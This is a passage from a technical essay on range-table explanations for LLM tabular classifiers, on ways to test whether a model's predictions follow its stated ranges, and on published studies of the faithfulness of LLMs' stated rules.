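Ranges describe features one at a time, so they miss patterns that depend on a combination. Suppose a plant thrives in dry shade and wet sun but dies in dry sun and wet shade, a pattern called exclusive-or. The thriving plants cover the full range of moisture and light, and so do the dying ones. The two boxes are therefore identical and the box rule never gives an answer, even though moisture and light together predict the outcome perfectly.

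Diagonal boundaries are more common in practice. The body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and doctors usually count adults with an index of 25 or more as overweight. At 80 kg, someone 1.60 m tall has an index of 31, and someone 1.90 m tall has an index of 22. Among adults from 1.50 to 2.00 m, both classes include people of every height, and both include weights from about 56 to 100 kg. A table of height and weight ranges therefore can't classify anyone in that weight range. Adding the index as a column would solve the problem, but working out which columns to add is feature engineering, which LML-DAP is supposed to make unnecessary.

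Separate ranges also allow combinations of values that never occur. A flower with petals 3.0 cm long and 1.8 cm wide could fit versicolor, because each number is within its range. Yet every versicolor in the dataset with petals at least 1.5 cm wide has petals at least 4.2 cm long. A botanist might notice that such a flower is odd, but the table doesn't show it.

### Older box classifiers

Analysts have long used the box rule to turn satellite images into maps. Each pixel is a case, its brightness in each band of wavelengths is a feature, and the classes are types of land cover such as water or forest. The University of Twente's *Classification Algorithm*, a teaching page, calls this the box classifier and presents it as the simplest method. The analyst sets each class's limits from its minimum and maximum or from its mean and standard deviation. A pixel outside every box is labeled "unknown".

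In parallelepiped classification, as NV5 Geospatial Software describes it for its image-analysis program ENVI, a pixel that falls within the ranges of several classes gets the label of the class the program checks first. With the true Iris ranges, this rule classifies 142 flowers correctly if the program checks versicolor before virginica, but only 132 in the opposite order. The order is arbitrary and isn't specified by the ranges, yet it changes the accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

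*Classification Algorithm* adds that hardly anyone uses the box classifier in practice. One of the usual alternatives assigns a pixel to the class with the nearest mean, much like the prototype formula in ProtoLLM. The other, maximum likelihood, also accounts for the size, shape and orientation of each class's cluster of points, so it can represent a diagonal pattern. Both assign every pixel to a class unless the analyst sets a distance limit.

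*A modification to hyper-rectangle supervised classification method for high resolution satellite imagery* traces the method's serious errors to pixels that lie in several boxes or in none. It uses only two bands at a time, then classifies the leftover pixels by other properties of their spectrum. The choice of bands matters because removing features can never reduce the overlap between two given boxes. In Iris, the two petal measurements leave the same 26 flowers undecided as all four features do. With only the sepal measurements, 49 of the 50 versicolors also fall in the virginica box.

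Machine-learning researchers faced the same difficulty with fuzzy min-max networks, which Patrick Simpson introduced in 1992 and which *Hyperbox based machine learning algorithms* (2019) surveys. These networks learn boxes from labelled cases, and a class may have more than one box. For each new training case, the network expands a box of the same class to include it, or creates another box if the expanded one would be too large. A case's degree of membership in a box falls with distance from the box's edge, so the network can assign a case outside every box to the class it fits best.

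After each expansion, the network checks whether the enlarged box overlaps a box of another class on every feature. If so, it contracts both boxes along the feature where they overlap least. With one box per species and all features rescaled from 0 to 1, versicolor and virginica overlap least in petal length, from 4.5 to 5.1 cm. Contraction moves both bounds to the midpoint, 4.8 cm. After this, 141 flowers fit only the right class, up from 124, and four lie exactly on the shared edge. But five fit only the wrong class, because the boxes no longer contain all the flowers used to build them.

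Contraction thus changes what a range means. Before contraction, the versicolor range showed how long versicolor petals can be. Afterwards, 4.8 cm is the point where the classifier switches to virginica, and an auditor who reads it as the longest versicolor petal will be wrong. Thirty years after Simpson's paper, Alhroob, Mohammed and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of contraction process issue in fuzzy min-max models*, still count contraction among the major challenges for these networks because of its effect on classification.

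Several boxes per class can represent patterns that a single box can't. The plant example needs two for each outcome: dry shade and wet sun for thriving, dry sun and wet shade for dying. But *Hyperbox based machine learning algorithms* notes that networks can end up with too many boxes to yield readable rules, and that they remain sensitive to outliers. LML-DAP allows only one row per class, which keeps the table short but rules out using multiple boxes.

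### Cut-offs proposed by LLMs

An LLM could state where one class ends and the next begins instead of describing each class. *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering* (Lim and Yoon, 2025) tested how well LLMs do this. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo and five small open models on eight two-class datasets covering medicine, finance and soybean varieties. Each LLM received a description of the task and the features, sometimes with up to 16 labelled rows. It had to fill in a threshold for each important feature, such as the maximum heart rate below which a patient probably has heart disease.

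This differs from a range table in two ways. The LLM gives one cut-off per numeric feature instead of a minimum and maximum for each class, and it is given few or no rows, so it has to rely largely on prior knowledge of the subject. The results are therefore evidence about an LLM's prior knowledge of where classes separate, not about how accurately it can read a column of numbers.

For comparison, Lim and Yoon computed the cut-off v* that best separates the classes in the data, as measured by AUC. They scored the LLM's cut-off v by

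1 − |N(v) − N(v*)|,

where N rescales the feature so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1. A perfect cut-off scores 1.

The scores varied considerably between models and datasets. Mistral 7B performed poorly and hallucinated answers for a heart-attack dataset with 111 features and for the soybean dataset, which was probably not in its training data. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, labelled rows improved the cut-offs on four datasets, made no notable difference on one, and did not help or made them worse on the other three.

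The choice of rows shown to the LLM often mattered more than their number. Lim and Yoon compared random rows with rows chosen to be especially helpful or unhelpful, based on where their values lay relative to the best cut-off. Helpful and unhelpful rows gave substantially different results, though on two datasets the gap narrowed as the number of rows increased. An auditor who finds a cut-off in an LLM's rule should check which examples were in the prompt, because the same model might have written a different cut-off given other examples.

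A high score doesn't guarantee a good cut-off. For example, the 100 versicolor and virginica irises have petals between 1.0 and 2.5 cm wide. Calling every flower with petals at least 1.7 cm wide a virginica misclassifies six of them, and no other cut-off on petal width does better. A cut-off of 1.4 cm misclassifies 22, but it still scores 0.8 because it is off by only a fifth of the range. The number of extra errors depends on how many cases lie between the two cut-offs, which the score doesn't measure. An outlier can also raise the score by widening the range, which makes the same error a smaller fraction of it.

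Lim and Yoon also tested whether better rules lead to better predictions. They started from FeatLLM, a method in which an LLM writes ten sets of rules and a classifier combines them. Keeping only the three highest-scoring sets raised the AUC on a credit dataset from 52.3 to 57.8 when four labelled rows were available. This relative gain of 10.5% was the largest in the study, but it may be due to chance, since the standard deviations over three runs were 8.4 and 5.4 points. On an income dataset, the selection made no real difference.

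The selection also combined the score for cut-offs with scores for choosing the right features and the right direction of their effect, so it is unclear how much the cut-offs contributed. The reference values came from dataset statistics, which someone with only four labelled rows wouldn't have. Lim and Yoon suggest that domain experts could supply the criteria in practice, but they did not test this.

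### What an overlap warning should contain

An overlap warning can make up for part of what the ranges lack, but it has to be more specific than LML-DAP's comment on versicolor. Code could add this one to the versicolor and virginica rows:

Versicolor and virginica overlap where petals are 4.5–5.1 cm long and 1.4–1.8 cm wide. Of the 26 training flowers in this region, 18 are versicolor and 8 are virginica.

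The warning gives the intervals for both petal measurements because a flower is ambiguous only if it falls within both. It can omit the sepal measurements, since their ranges exclude none of these 26 flowers. The auditor can use the counts to judge how serious the overlap is, since a region with 25 versicolors and one virginica would require much less caution.

Ideally, the warning also includes a feature that helps distinguish the classes within the region, such as petal width for these flowers. Five of the six with petals 1.8 cm wide are virginica, and 17 of the 20 with narrower petals are versicolor. The flower with petals of 4.7 by 1.6 cm is therefore probably a versicolor, although the box rule doesn't determine its class. An auditor who knows this has a reason to question a prediction of virginica.

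The counts also depend on how common each class is. Iris contains 50 flowers of each species, and 31% of the flowers in the overlap are virginica. In a meadow where versicolor is nine times as common as virginica, that share would be only about 5%. A bank has the same problem if its training file contains equal numbers of repaid and defaulted loans but most of its customers repay. A warning should therefore include the class proportions in the training data, so that readers can adjust if theirs differ.

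A table of classes can't include warnings about cases that fit none of its rows, so the program has to check each new case against the ranges. In the test that leaves out one flower at a time, this check flags 32 of the 150 flowers, 20 because they fit two classes and 12 because they fit none. It misses the six that fit only the wrong class.

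## How can one test whether the model follows the ranges it states?

A prediction in LML-DAP may depend on the retrieved rows and the model's prior knowledge as well as the range table, so reading the table can't show whether the model followed it. For most flowers, all three imply the same class. If a flower's petals are 1.4 cm long, for example, all three imply setosa, so the answer "setosa" doesn't show which of them the model used.

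Accuracy doesn't show whether a model follows its stated ranges either. Five versicolors fit only the virginica row of the printed Iris table, so a model that followed the table would misclassify them, and a model that classified them correctly would be using something else. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels in tests of faithfulness, because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should do.

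An auditor therefore has to compare the table with the model's behaviour, and create cases where the table, the rows and prior knowledge disagree. The six tests below do this. Nobody appears to have published such tests of LML-DAP, so the example results are invented, except for a few calculated from the Iris data.

### Running the ranges as code

The easiest test is to run the box rule as ordinary code on new cases and compare its predictions with the model's. Let C(x) be the class that the box rule gives for case x, and g(x) the model's prediction. Replay agreement is the share of N cases, each fitting exactly one class, for which C(x) = g(x).

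Jacovi and Goldberg call this kind of score fidelity. It rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If the rules and the model give different answers, the rules are unfaithful, at least for those cases. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that the rules are faithful, because different reasoning can lead to the same answer.

Auditors should separately report cases that fit no class or more than one. Suppose that in a test of 200 flowers, 150 fit one class, 30 fit both versicolor and virginica, and 20 fit none. The model picks the matching class for 141 of the 150, or 94%. Counting the other 50 flowers as disagreements would lower the figure to 71%, while silently leaving them out would hide that the stated ranges don't determine a class for a quarter of the flowers. For the 30 that fit two classes, the auditor can still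 check whether the model chooses one of the two. For the 20 that fit none, the auditor may be able to infer from the model's answers what it uses instead, such as the nearest average.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, handle undecided cases in a similar way. They test whether a person who reads a model's answer and explanation for one input can infer its answers to related inputs, which they call counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's answers, leaving out inputs for which the explanation implies nothing. Generality measures how varied the remaining inputs are. Replay agreement is a form of precision in which code makes the inferences instead of a reader. It needs to be reported with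 the number of cases the table decides, because very narrow ranges could give high agreement on very few cases.

A high figure may also just reflect a common class. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 920 of 1,000 applicants will repay, and the box rule agrees with it on 900 of the 1,000. A rule that always answered "repay" would agree on 920. If the box rule predicts repayment for 930 applicants, it matches only 25 of the 80 defaults that the model predicts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement A with the agreement Aₑ expected by chance:

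κ = (A − Aₑ)/(1 − Aₑ)

Here the agreement expected by chance is Aₑ = 0.92 × 0.93 + 0.08 × 0.07 = 0.861, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, found the same problem with accuracy. A language model trained on tables scored 94.9% on a stroke dataset, the same score as always predicting the most common class. For replay agreement, the right baseline is always predicting the class that the model predicts most often, which may differ from the most common true class.

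Even a good kappa doesn't prove that a classifier uses the ranges. For example, a classifier that has never received a range table might look only at petal width, one of the four features, and answer setosa below 0.8 cm, virginica from 1.7 cm upwards, and versicolor in between. It would still agree with the box rule applied with the true ranges on 122 of the 124 irises that fit a single class, a replay agreement of 98%.

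### Editing the table

The second test is to change the table while keeping the case the same. If the ranges determine the prediction, it should change to the one the box rule specifies for the new table.

The closest published template for such a test is *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026). In its tasks, an LLM first writes an intermediate structure, such as a marked checklist for grading a chemistry answer, and then gives a decision. Code can calculate the decision that any such structure implies. Somov and colleagues edit the structure, return it to the model and ask for the decision again. F_ID is the share of cases in which the original decision matches the original structure. F_Strong is stricter and counts a case only if the new decision also matches the edited structure. If F_Strong is much lower than F_ID, the model looked consistent but often didn't respond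 properly to the edit.

The auditor could swap the versicolor and virginica rows of a range table, including the averages and comments. In a hypothetical test of 100 flowers that each fit only one of these species, 95 predictions match the original table, so F_ID is 95%. After the swap, 38 predictions match the new table. For 36 of those 38 flowers, the earlier prediction had also matched the original table, so F_Strong is 36%.

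A smaller edit gives more local information. If the auditor lowers versicolor's maximum petal length from 4.9 to 4.6 cm, the ambiguous flower with petals of 4.7 by 1.6 cm now fits only virginica. A flower with 4.2 cm petals that fitted only versicolor before the edit still does, so its prediction should stay the same.

In LML-DAP, editing the table before the LLM writes its query can also change which rows are retrieved. To isolate the table's direct influence, the auditor should keep the rows from the original run and edit only the table in the final prompt.

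The saved rows then contradict a swapped table, which has only the same priority as the rows. The prediction prompt also contains an instruction to ignore noise and data poisoning, and a table that gives virginica the smaller petals may look like either. A model that resists the swap could therefore be following its instructions. The test measures how much weight the model gives the ranges relative to the other evidence, and small, believable edits are a fairer test than a swap.

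A model may also fail to follow an edited table because it makes mistakes in applying it. To distinguish such mistakes from ignoring the edit, Somov and colleagues have the model pass the structure to a software tool that calculates the decision. If the model passes on the edited structure, it has followed the edit. With ranges, a simpler control is to ask the model in a separate prompt which rows of the table a flower fits. If it answers correctly there but ignores the ranges when classifying, arithmetic errors don't explain the failure.

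The auditor can also delete the table, but needs a baseline for how often predictions change for other reasons. In another invented example, 9% of predictions change without the table. If 4% change when the auditor repeats the same prompt, and 7% change when the auditor reorders the table's rows, little of the 9% is due to losing the ranges.

### Moving a case across a bound

The third test keeps the table fixed and raises one flower's petal length from 4.0 to 5.5 cm in steps of 0.1 cm, leaving its sepals at 6.0 by 2.8 cm and its petal width at 1.6 cm. According to the printed ranges, the flower fits only versicolor up to 4.4 cm, both versicolor and virginica from 4.5 to 4.9 cm, and only virginica from 5.0 cm. If the model follows these ranges, its prediction should change somewhere between 4.4 and 5.0 cm.

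Suppose an auditor repeats this with 40 flowers whose ranges imply the same pattern. The prediction changes inside the expected interval for 28 flowers, changes elsewhere for seven, and never changes for five. In this invented example, the stated bounds locate the model's decision boundary for 70% of the flowers. The petal-width classifier described above would fail every time, because it ignores petal length.

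If there are few features, an auditor can map the entire boundary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked LLMs to predict income for all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. They tested each changed case in a new conversation so that the earlier answer couldn't influence the new one. On the Iris dataset, a full grid in steps of 0.1 cm would take about 1.4 million queries, so it is more practical to change the measurements of selected flowers so that they cross selected bounds.

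Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that changing one feature at a time misses how features interact, and that artificial changes can produce cases that never occur. They instead use real rows that differ from the original case in at most two features. An auditor with enough data could similarly look for pairs of real flowers that fall on opposite sides of a bound.

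Mayne, Kang and colleagues also measure how much an explanation adds. A second LLM predicts the first one's answer to the changed case, once without the explanation and once with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two steps. The normalised simulatability gain is

(accuracy with − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy at predicting the model's outputs from 80% to 88%, it removes 40% of the errors. For a range table, the same measure would show whether the ranges help predict the model beyond what someone could guess from general knowledge. But correct ranges can help predict any accurate classifier, including one that doesn't use them.

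Moving a single case across the range has the same weakness. A competent classifier will switch from versicolor to virginica near the true border whether or not it uses the stated range. It helps to combine the second and third tests, so that the auditor lowers versicolor's maximum to 4.6 cm and then moves the flower across the range again. If the model still answers versicolor at 4.8 cm, the written bound doesn't control the switch.

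LML-DAP gives a written reason with each prediction, which allows another check. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a measure that correlates whether a change to a case alters the decision with whether the explanation mentions the change. Suppose 20 of 100 changes alter the prediction, and the reasons mention the changed feature in 16 of those 20 cases and in 64 of the other 80. The rate is 80% in both groups, so the correlation is zero, and an auditor cannot use a mention to judge whether the feature influenced the prediction.

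### Withholding the retrieved rows

To find out how much the table contributes alongside the rows, the auditor can run the same case with both, with each alone, and with neither. The instruction about equal priority has to go when one of them is missing. Many LLM services report a probability for each possible answer, and where they don't, the auditor can ask repeatedly and count the answers. For one flower, the results might be:

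| Prompt contains | Probability of versicolor (invented) |
|---|---|
| Table and rows | 0.90 |
| Table only | 0.60 |
| Rows only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.55 |

These figures correspond to two widely used measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations that highlight parts of a text. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes sufficiency as the change in the model's confidence when it receives only the highlighted part, and comprehensiveness as the change when it receives everything else. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. If the table is the highlighted part, its sufficiency here is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. The rows could produce nearly the same confidence without the table. The table alone raises the model's confidence by only 0.05 over what it reaches from the flower's measurements and prior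 knowledge.

Low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that the model ignores the table when it also has the rows. If each supplies enough information on its own, removing either changes little. A large change may only mean that the model handles an incomplete prompt badly. *ICE* (2026) compares the ERASER measure of comprehensiveness with a version that also removes random text. The two led to different conclusions in 44% of 120 set-ups, and in 92% of those cases only the ERASER result was favourable. Removing random words often had as much effect as removing the explanation.

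*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests an LLM system that predicts complications in young people with diabetes and cites the values in the medical record that support each prediction. Hiding the ten most important cited values changed the predicted risk by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for a control of ten values picked at random. This is good evidence that the cited values matter more than others. Scores with the same name can differ between papers in both direction and method. In this paper, a high sufficiency score, such as the reported 0.95, is good because it means that the cited values alone reproduce the prediction, and the comprehensiveness scores of 0.08 and 0.05 come from hiding one citation at a time.

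For LML-DAP, a comparable control would remove a random selection of the retrieved rows, or an unrelated passage as long as the table.

### Regenerating the table

An LLM can write a different table each time it reads the same data. The fifth test is to generate the table perhaps 20 times, sometimes with the data rows reordered, and compare the bounds. Suppose versicolor's maximum petal length is 4.9 cm in 12 tables and 5.1 cm in the other eight. Flowers with petals of 5.0 or 5.1 cm may then fit only virginica under the 12 tables but both species under the other eight. The auditor should count these flowers as well as the bounds that vary, because a bound can vary without affecting any case.

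The auditor can then classify the same flowers with each table, keeping the retrieved rows fixed. If the predictions don't change with the bounds, the bounds probably don't determine them. Jacovi and Goldberg make this argument more generally, calling an explanation method unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions.

Getting the same table every time isn't evidence that the model follows it. Ordinary code would produce the same correct minimum and maximum on each run, and the model could still classify without using them. Developers can make an LLM's output almost repeatable by setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but that hides how much the table would change with a slightly different prompt.

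### Looking for instability in the overlap

If the ranges describe the model, its predictions should be least certain where the ranges of two classes overlap. To test this, the auditor has the model classify each case ten times with slightly different wording, calls the case unstable if the answers differ, and checks whether the unstable cases fall in the overlap. In a similar test with 50 versions of a prompt, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 (70B) gave stable predictions about income except in a narrow band around its decision boundary.

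Suppose that in a test of 200 flowers, 35 lie in the overlap and 14 of these (40%) are unstable, compared with eight of the other 165 (5%). Instability would then be about eight times as common among the flowers flagged by the overlap warning. However, an auditor who reviewed only the flagged cases would miss eight of the 22 unstable flowers.

The auditor can repeat the calculation with errors instead of unstable predictions to see whether the warning helps find mistakes. Unlike instability, which depends only on the model, errors also depend on the correct labels. Neither result shows that the model uses the ranges, because flowers that resemble two species are difficult for almost any classifier.

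### Choosing the cases

The number of cases determines how precise the results can be. To estimate an agreement of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1/0.05² ≈ 138

independent cases. With 30 cases, the margin is about 11 points. Lower agreement requires more cases, up to about 384 if the true figure is 50%. Sixteen versions of one flower with different petal lengths don't count as 16 independent cases, because they share the other three measurements.

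The auditor needs 138 cases for each group that gets a separate figure, and random sampling fills the smaller groups slowly. In Iris, 26 of 150 flowers fit two classes, so an auditor would need about 800 flowers to find 138 of them. It is easier to select or construct cases near the stated bounds and report them separately from typical ones. Agreement on a random sample shows how often the table will mislead someone in practice, while agreement near the bounds distinguishes the stated rule from others that give the same answers on easy cases. A model's predictions might match its table for 98% of typical flowers but only 60% of those within 0.2 cm of a bound. The test rows in LML-DAP are poorly suited to checking agreement near the bounds, because averaging pairs of flowers moves them away from the edges.

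The cases should also be new to the model. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) hid values in the rows of public datasets and had LLMs choose the right ones from five options. Four of six models did significantly better than chance on Iris. None did on Mushroom, but Silvestri and colleagues stress that their method can't prove a model has never encountered a dataset.

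Private data are safest for this test. If an auditor has only public data, two of the changes that Silvestri and colleagues used can help: replacing the names of features and classes with codes, and mirroring the numbers within each column. For example, iris petals range from 1.0 to 6.9 cm in length, so a length of x becomes 7.9 − x, and setosa now has the longest petals. If the auditor changes the rows, the table and the new cases in the same way, the box rule gives every flower the same class as before. A model that applies the ranges should also give the same classes, but one that has memorized setosa as the species with small petals may not.

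### Checking the tests themselves

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tested the measures of faithfulness themselves and observed that they can contradict each other. It proposed judging a measure by its diagnosticity, the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score.

Checking a measure of faithfulness requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such pairs in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing what a model treats as fact. For example, one version of the model treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. Both answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but each version's explanation is faithful only to that version. Across four tasks, all seven measures tested often did no better than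 chance. Measures with a continuous score did better than those with a yes-or-no result, which is a reason to record the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

A statistically significant difference can even be in the wrong direction. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), every measure clearly distinguished a model with more faithful reasoning from one with less, but one measure ranked them in the wrong order.

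Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that tests that remove or change parts of the input are unsuitable for LLMs, because the same prompt can produce different answers, a missing comma can change a prediction, and a model may answer from prior knowledge after the relevant information has been removed. These are serious objections to treating any change in the output as evidence. Repeated runs, harmless edits and unfamiliar data reduce the first two problems and part of the third. Range tables also have an advantage over most written explanations, because the box rule specifies in advance which class an edited table implies. Random variation is less likely to produce that class than to change the answer at all.

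An auditor can also try the tests on two systems already known to follow the ranges or not: code that applies the box rule, and an LLM that classifies from retrieved rows and never receives the table. A good test should give the first system a high score and the second a low one. Replay agreement may barely separate them on Iris, since the petal-width classifier reached 98% without any table. Swapping the versicolor and virginica ranges separates them clearly. In the first system, every flower that fits only one of the two species changes class, while the second system's answers change only as much as they would between repeated runs of the same prompt.

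## What have tests of LLMs' stated rules found?

No published study appears to have tested whether an LLM follows a range table. The closest studies ask an LLM for a rule, for the direction of a feature's effect, or for a change that would alter its answer, and compare the reply with the LLM's predictions. In most of them, the LLM classifies from labelled rows or general knowledge, with no written rule in the prompt. They therefore measure how well LLMs describe their own predictions more than how well they apply ranges they are given.

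### Rules written alongside predictions

Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty classification tasks with two numeric features each. Some contained simple clusters, others circles, spirals or checkerboards. Each prompt had 160 labelled points and 40 unlabelled ones. In a single reply, Claude had to return 40 predictions, an explanation in words, and the rule as a line of code. Garnelo and Czarnecki ran the code to draw the rule's decision boundary, then judged qualitatively whether the predictions and the rule matched the pattern in the data.

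The predictions and the stated rule both matched in six of the 20 tasks. In four more, the predictions largely matched but the rule didn't, although it sounded plausible. In the other ten, neither matched.

These counts show whether the rules fit the data, but not always whether Claude followed them. In the four tasks with good predictions and a bad rule, the rule clearly doesn't account for the predictions. But in the ten failures, the wrong rule and wrong predictions might still agree, which would make the rule faithful. In the six successes, Claude may have reached the right answers some other way. Replay agreement would help here, but the paper doesn't report it, even though each rule is already code that could run on the 40 points. Claude also did each task only once, so a second run might give different counts.

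Most of these rules are harder to write than a table of value ranges. For example, one range per feature can't describe a spiral. But the rules use only two features, far fewer than most tabular datasets have.

Another experiment gives a better idea of how Claude classified the points. This time the prompt contained 60 labelled points, and Claude labelled a grid of 400 others. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared its answers with those of 252 versions of conventional classifiers. The best match was a Gaussian process, which agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest known point, agreed on 91.0%. Both depend mainly on nearby examples, as do the best matches for a second LLM, Qwen3-235B-A22B. If an LLM classified flowers this way in LML-DAP, it would rely on the retrieved rows most similar to the new flower. The range table would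 then predict its answers only when the ranges and those rows indicated the same class.

Similar outputs don't prove that an LLM computes distances, and the similarity disappeared in wider tables. On 11 datasets with 4 to 60 features, none of the 252 classifiers agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki also replaced some of each classifier's answers with the most common class, at a rate that depended on the number of features. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points, so Claude wasn't simply behaving like a standard method that gives the most common class more often in wide tables. The classifiers included decision trees, which can apply the same kind of cut-offs as a range table and combine them more flexibly, so a range table is unlikely to describe Claude's predictions on these datasets much better than the trees did.

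To check whether Claude did badly on wide tables only because those datasets were harder, Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns with varying numbers of random weighted sums of the original ones. Eight conventional classifiers did equally well or better as columns were added, while Claude got worse. Claude could still read the columns, since it nearly always found and copied the correct answer when one of up to 60 columns contained it. It seems to have trouble combining many columns. The box rule combines them simply, by requiring every value to be in range, and an LLM may find that easier than learning a pattern from examples.

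Garnelo and Czarnecki moved one class away from the other in steps until the two no longer overlapped. The conventional methods then succeeded, but Claude closed only about 40% of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common class and perfect accuracy. So in wide tables, an LLM can make many mistakes unrelated to overlap, which a warning about overlap won't flag.

All these results come from models working in a single pass without tools. Stronger LLMs have appeared since, and an LLM that can run code could avoid many of the errors.

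### Memorised datasets

A model's stated rule can also agree with its predictions because both come from memory. The test that removed one class from the prompt showed memorization of two datasets besides Iris and Wine. Claude recovered almost all the missing labels in a breast-cancer dataset and many in a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki left all four datasets out of their main analysis.

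Gorla and Puduppully cite earlier research in which GPT-4 consistently reproduced the entire Iris and Wine datasets. They also examined five papers on language models for tabular data and found that none had checked for memorisation, even though all five used public datasets.

LLMs differ widely in what they can recite. Silvestri and colleagues applied an existing test in which an LLM has to complete rows of a dataset exactly. On Iris, Qwen-32B got 182 of 250 right and Llama-8B got five. On the equally famous Adult and Titanic datasets, tests of this kind found almost nothing, but their other results contradict this, so an LLM that can't recite a table may still have learned from it.

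An LLM that has memorised the Iris dataset could write a nearly correct range table without reading the rows. Iris examples, though useful for explaining range tables, are therefore poor evidence that LLMs follow the tables.

### Directions and boundaries

A range table implies the direction of each feature's effect. Virginica's petal-length range is higher than versicolor's, so longer petals should move the prediction towards virginica. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can state such directions correctly. It used four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and three financial datasets on company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences.

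AlMarri and colleagues had the LLM label each feature's impact as positive, neutral or negative. They compared these labels with SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. They counted a feature's actual effect as positive if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise.

The four models were right 25% to 50% of the time on average, and 29% to 57% when the prompt also asked for a reason. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Some mistakes were about the most influential features. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models answer based on a feature's name. A word like "profit" implies a direction, regardless of how the model actually uses the number.

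The wording of the question may explain part of the mismatch, because it was about the feature's impact "on the classification task", not on the model's own answers. A reply could therefore be correct about real companies without describing how the model classifies them. These LLMs were also weak classifiers, with average AUCs between 53% and 64%, so some of the measured directions may be mostly noise.

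Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked LLMs for something closer to a stated bound. They had seven models predict income, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Because they had each model's answer for every combination of values, they knew exactly where its predictions changed. They then asked the model to revise each case so that its answer would be the opposite. A revision is valid if the model changes its answer when given the revised case in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would work.

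The revisions were usually valid but far too large. OpenAI's o3 made only valid revisions on all three tasks, but they went further than necessary by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the distance across the dataset, depending on the task. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 in 46% of cases chose the largest house available, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of revisions were minimal.

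When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the minimal change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

Suppose an LLM starts classifying a certain flower as virginica when its petals reach 4.9 cm. A statement that 6.9 cm would change the answer is true but doesn't help an auditor locate the boundary, and a statement that 4.6 cm would change it is false. A range table has to avoid both problems because readers will take the end of a range as the place where the class stops.

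Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that neither unstable predictions nor poor arithmetic was the main cause of the failures. Of one model's invalid revisions, 91.4% stayed invalid under all 50 wordings of the prediction prompt. Models trained to reason at length correctly picked the closest of four cases 98–100% of the time but still failed at the main task. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. Its reasoning was often about the boundary of some other, unknown model instead. Instructing the model to predict its own answers at each step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

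The study shows that an auditor shouldn't accept a bound merely because the LLM that makes the predictions also wrote it. It doesn't show that an LLM that really applied a range table would fail, because that LLM could read the answer off the table, while the tested LLMs had no written boundary. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, but the study found no clear tendency for generally stronger models to do better.

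### The same table in another format

A range table gives the same class whether petal length comes first or last in the row, but an LLM may not. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested seven models on the same requests, written in several forms that all kept the necessary information. Three were LLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and four were typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

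On 3,481 rows from ten datasets, between 32% and 43% of each model's decisions changed under at least one of six rewrites of the table. Individual rewrites also had sizeable effects:

| Change to the request | Share of row decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Each row as a list, sentences, JSON or a Markdown table | 12–21% |
| Columns shuffled or reversed | 15–23% |
| Options renamed or reordered, open-weight LLMs | 14–30% |
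| Options renamed or reordered, three of the decision models | 2–8% |

Chance explains only a small part of this for the open-weight models, which changed 2–9% of their decisions when they received the identical request again. GPT-6 Luna ran with more randomness, so its 43% includes more changes due to chance. Reversing the order of the options changed 23% of decisions in the fourth decision model, which OpenAI built on GPT-6 Luna. Across the study's three kinds of task, at least 92% of that model's changes were to the option now listed first.

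These changes limit how well any fixed set of ranges can describe a model. Suppose a share d of its predictions differ between two column orders. The box rule gives each case the same class in both, so for those cases it can match at most one of the two predictions. Averaged over the two orders, replay agreement can't exceed

1 − d/2.

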